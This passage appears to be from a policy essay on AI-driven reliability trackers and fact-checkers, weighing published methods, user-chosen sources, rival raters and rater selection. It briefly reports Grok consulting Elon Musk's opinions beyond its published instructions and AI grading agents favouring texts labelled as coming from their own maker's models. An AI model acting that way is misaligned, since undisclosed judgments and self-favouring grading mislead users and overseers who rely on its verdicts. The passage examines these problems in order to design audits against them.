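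Publishing the method is one way to limit the power of whoever sets the standard. Forethought thinks it is probably essential for outsiders to be able to audit a reliability tracker's method, and perhaps its individual ratings. Critics could then see, for example, if it checks a politician's claims against sources hostile to her. But a method that relies on a language model contains judgments nobody has written down. Grok looked up Elon Musk's opinions although its published instructions didn't call for it, and the output of the model counting giraffe spots included a claim that it was honest. The maker should therefore also let critics run the tool on their own texts, including the same speech under different party names.

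Forethought also suggests letting users choose which sources to trust on controversial subjects. This stops one company from imposing its standard, but supporters and opponents of fluoridation would probably choose different sources and see different sentences marked in the same leaflet. This would bring back fragmentation, and each side could cite a fact-checker in its support. The tool could reduce the harm by showing every reader when a different choice of sources would change the verdict.

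Rival raters would make mistakes more visible, for the same reasons that rival auditors would, but there may not be many of them. Miller and colleagues report that of the 65 accounts that began X's entry test for AI note writers, 32 published a note and 19 are still active. More than half of the notes people see come from X's own writer. Rivals may also share errors if they use similar models, and they may favour their own side. Betley and colleagues had coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI grade texts that a single model had written. Anthropic's gave higher scores to texts labelled as coming from a Claude model, and OpenAI's favoured texts labelled as coming from a GPT model in one of two sets.

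Who chooses the rater also matters. Banks could pick the agency that rated their mortgage securities, and a politician who could pick her own fact-checker would choose a lenient one. A platform could avoid this by randomly assigning two unrelated raters to each claim and showing readers both verdicts when they differ. It could also have people from opposing parties check a sample of each rater's verdicts and publish how often the rater was wrong about each side.
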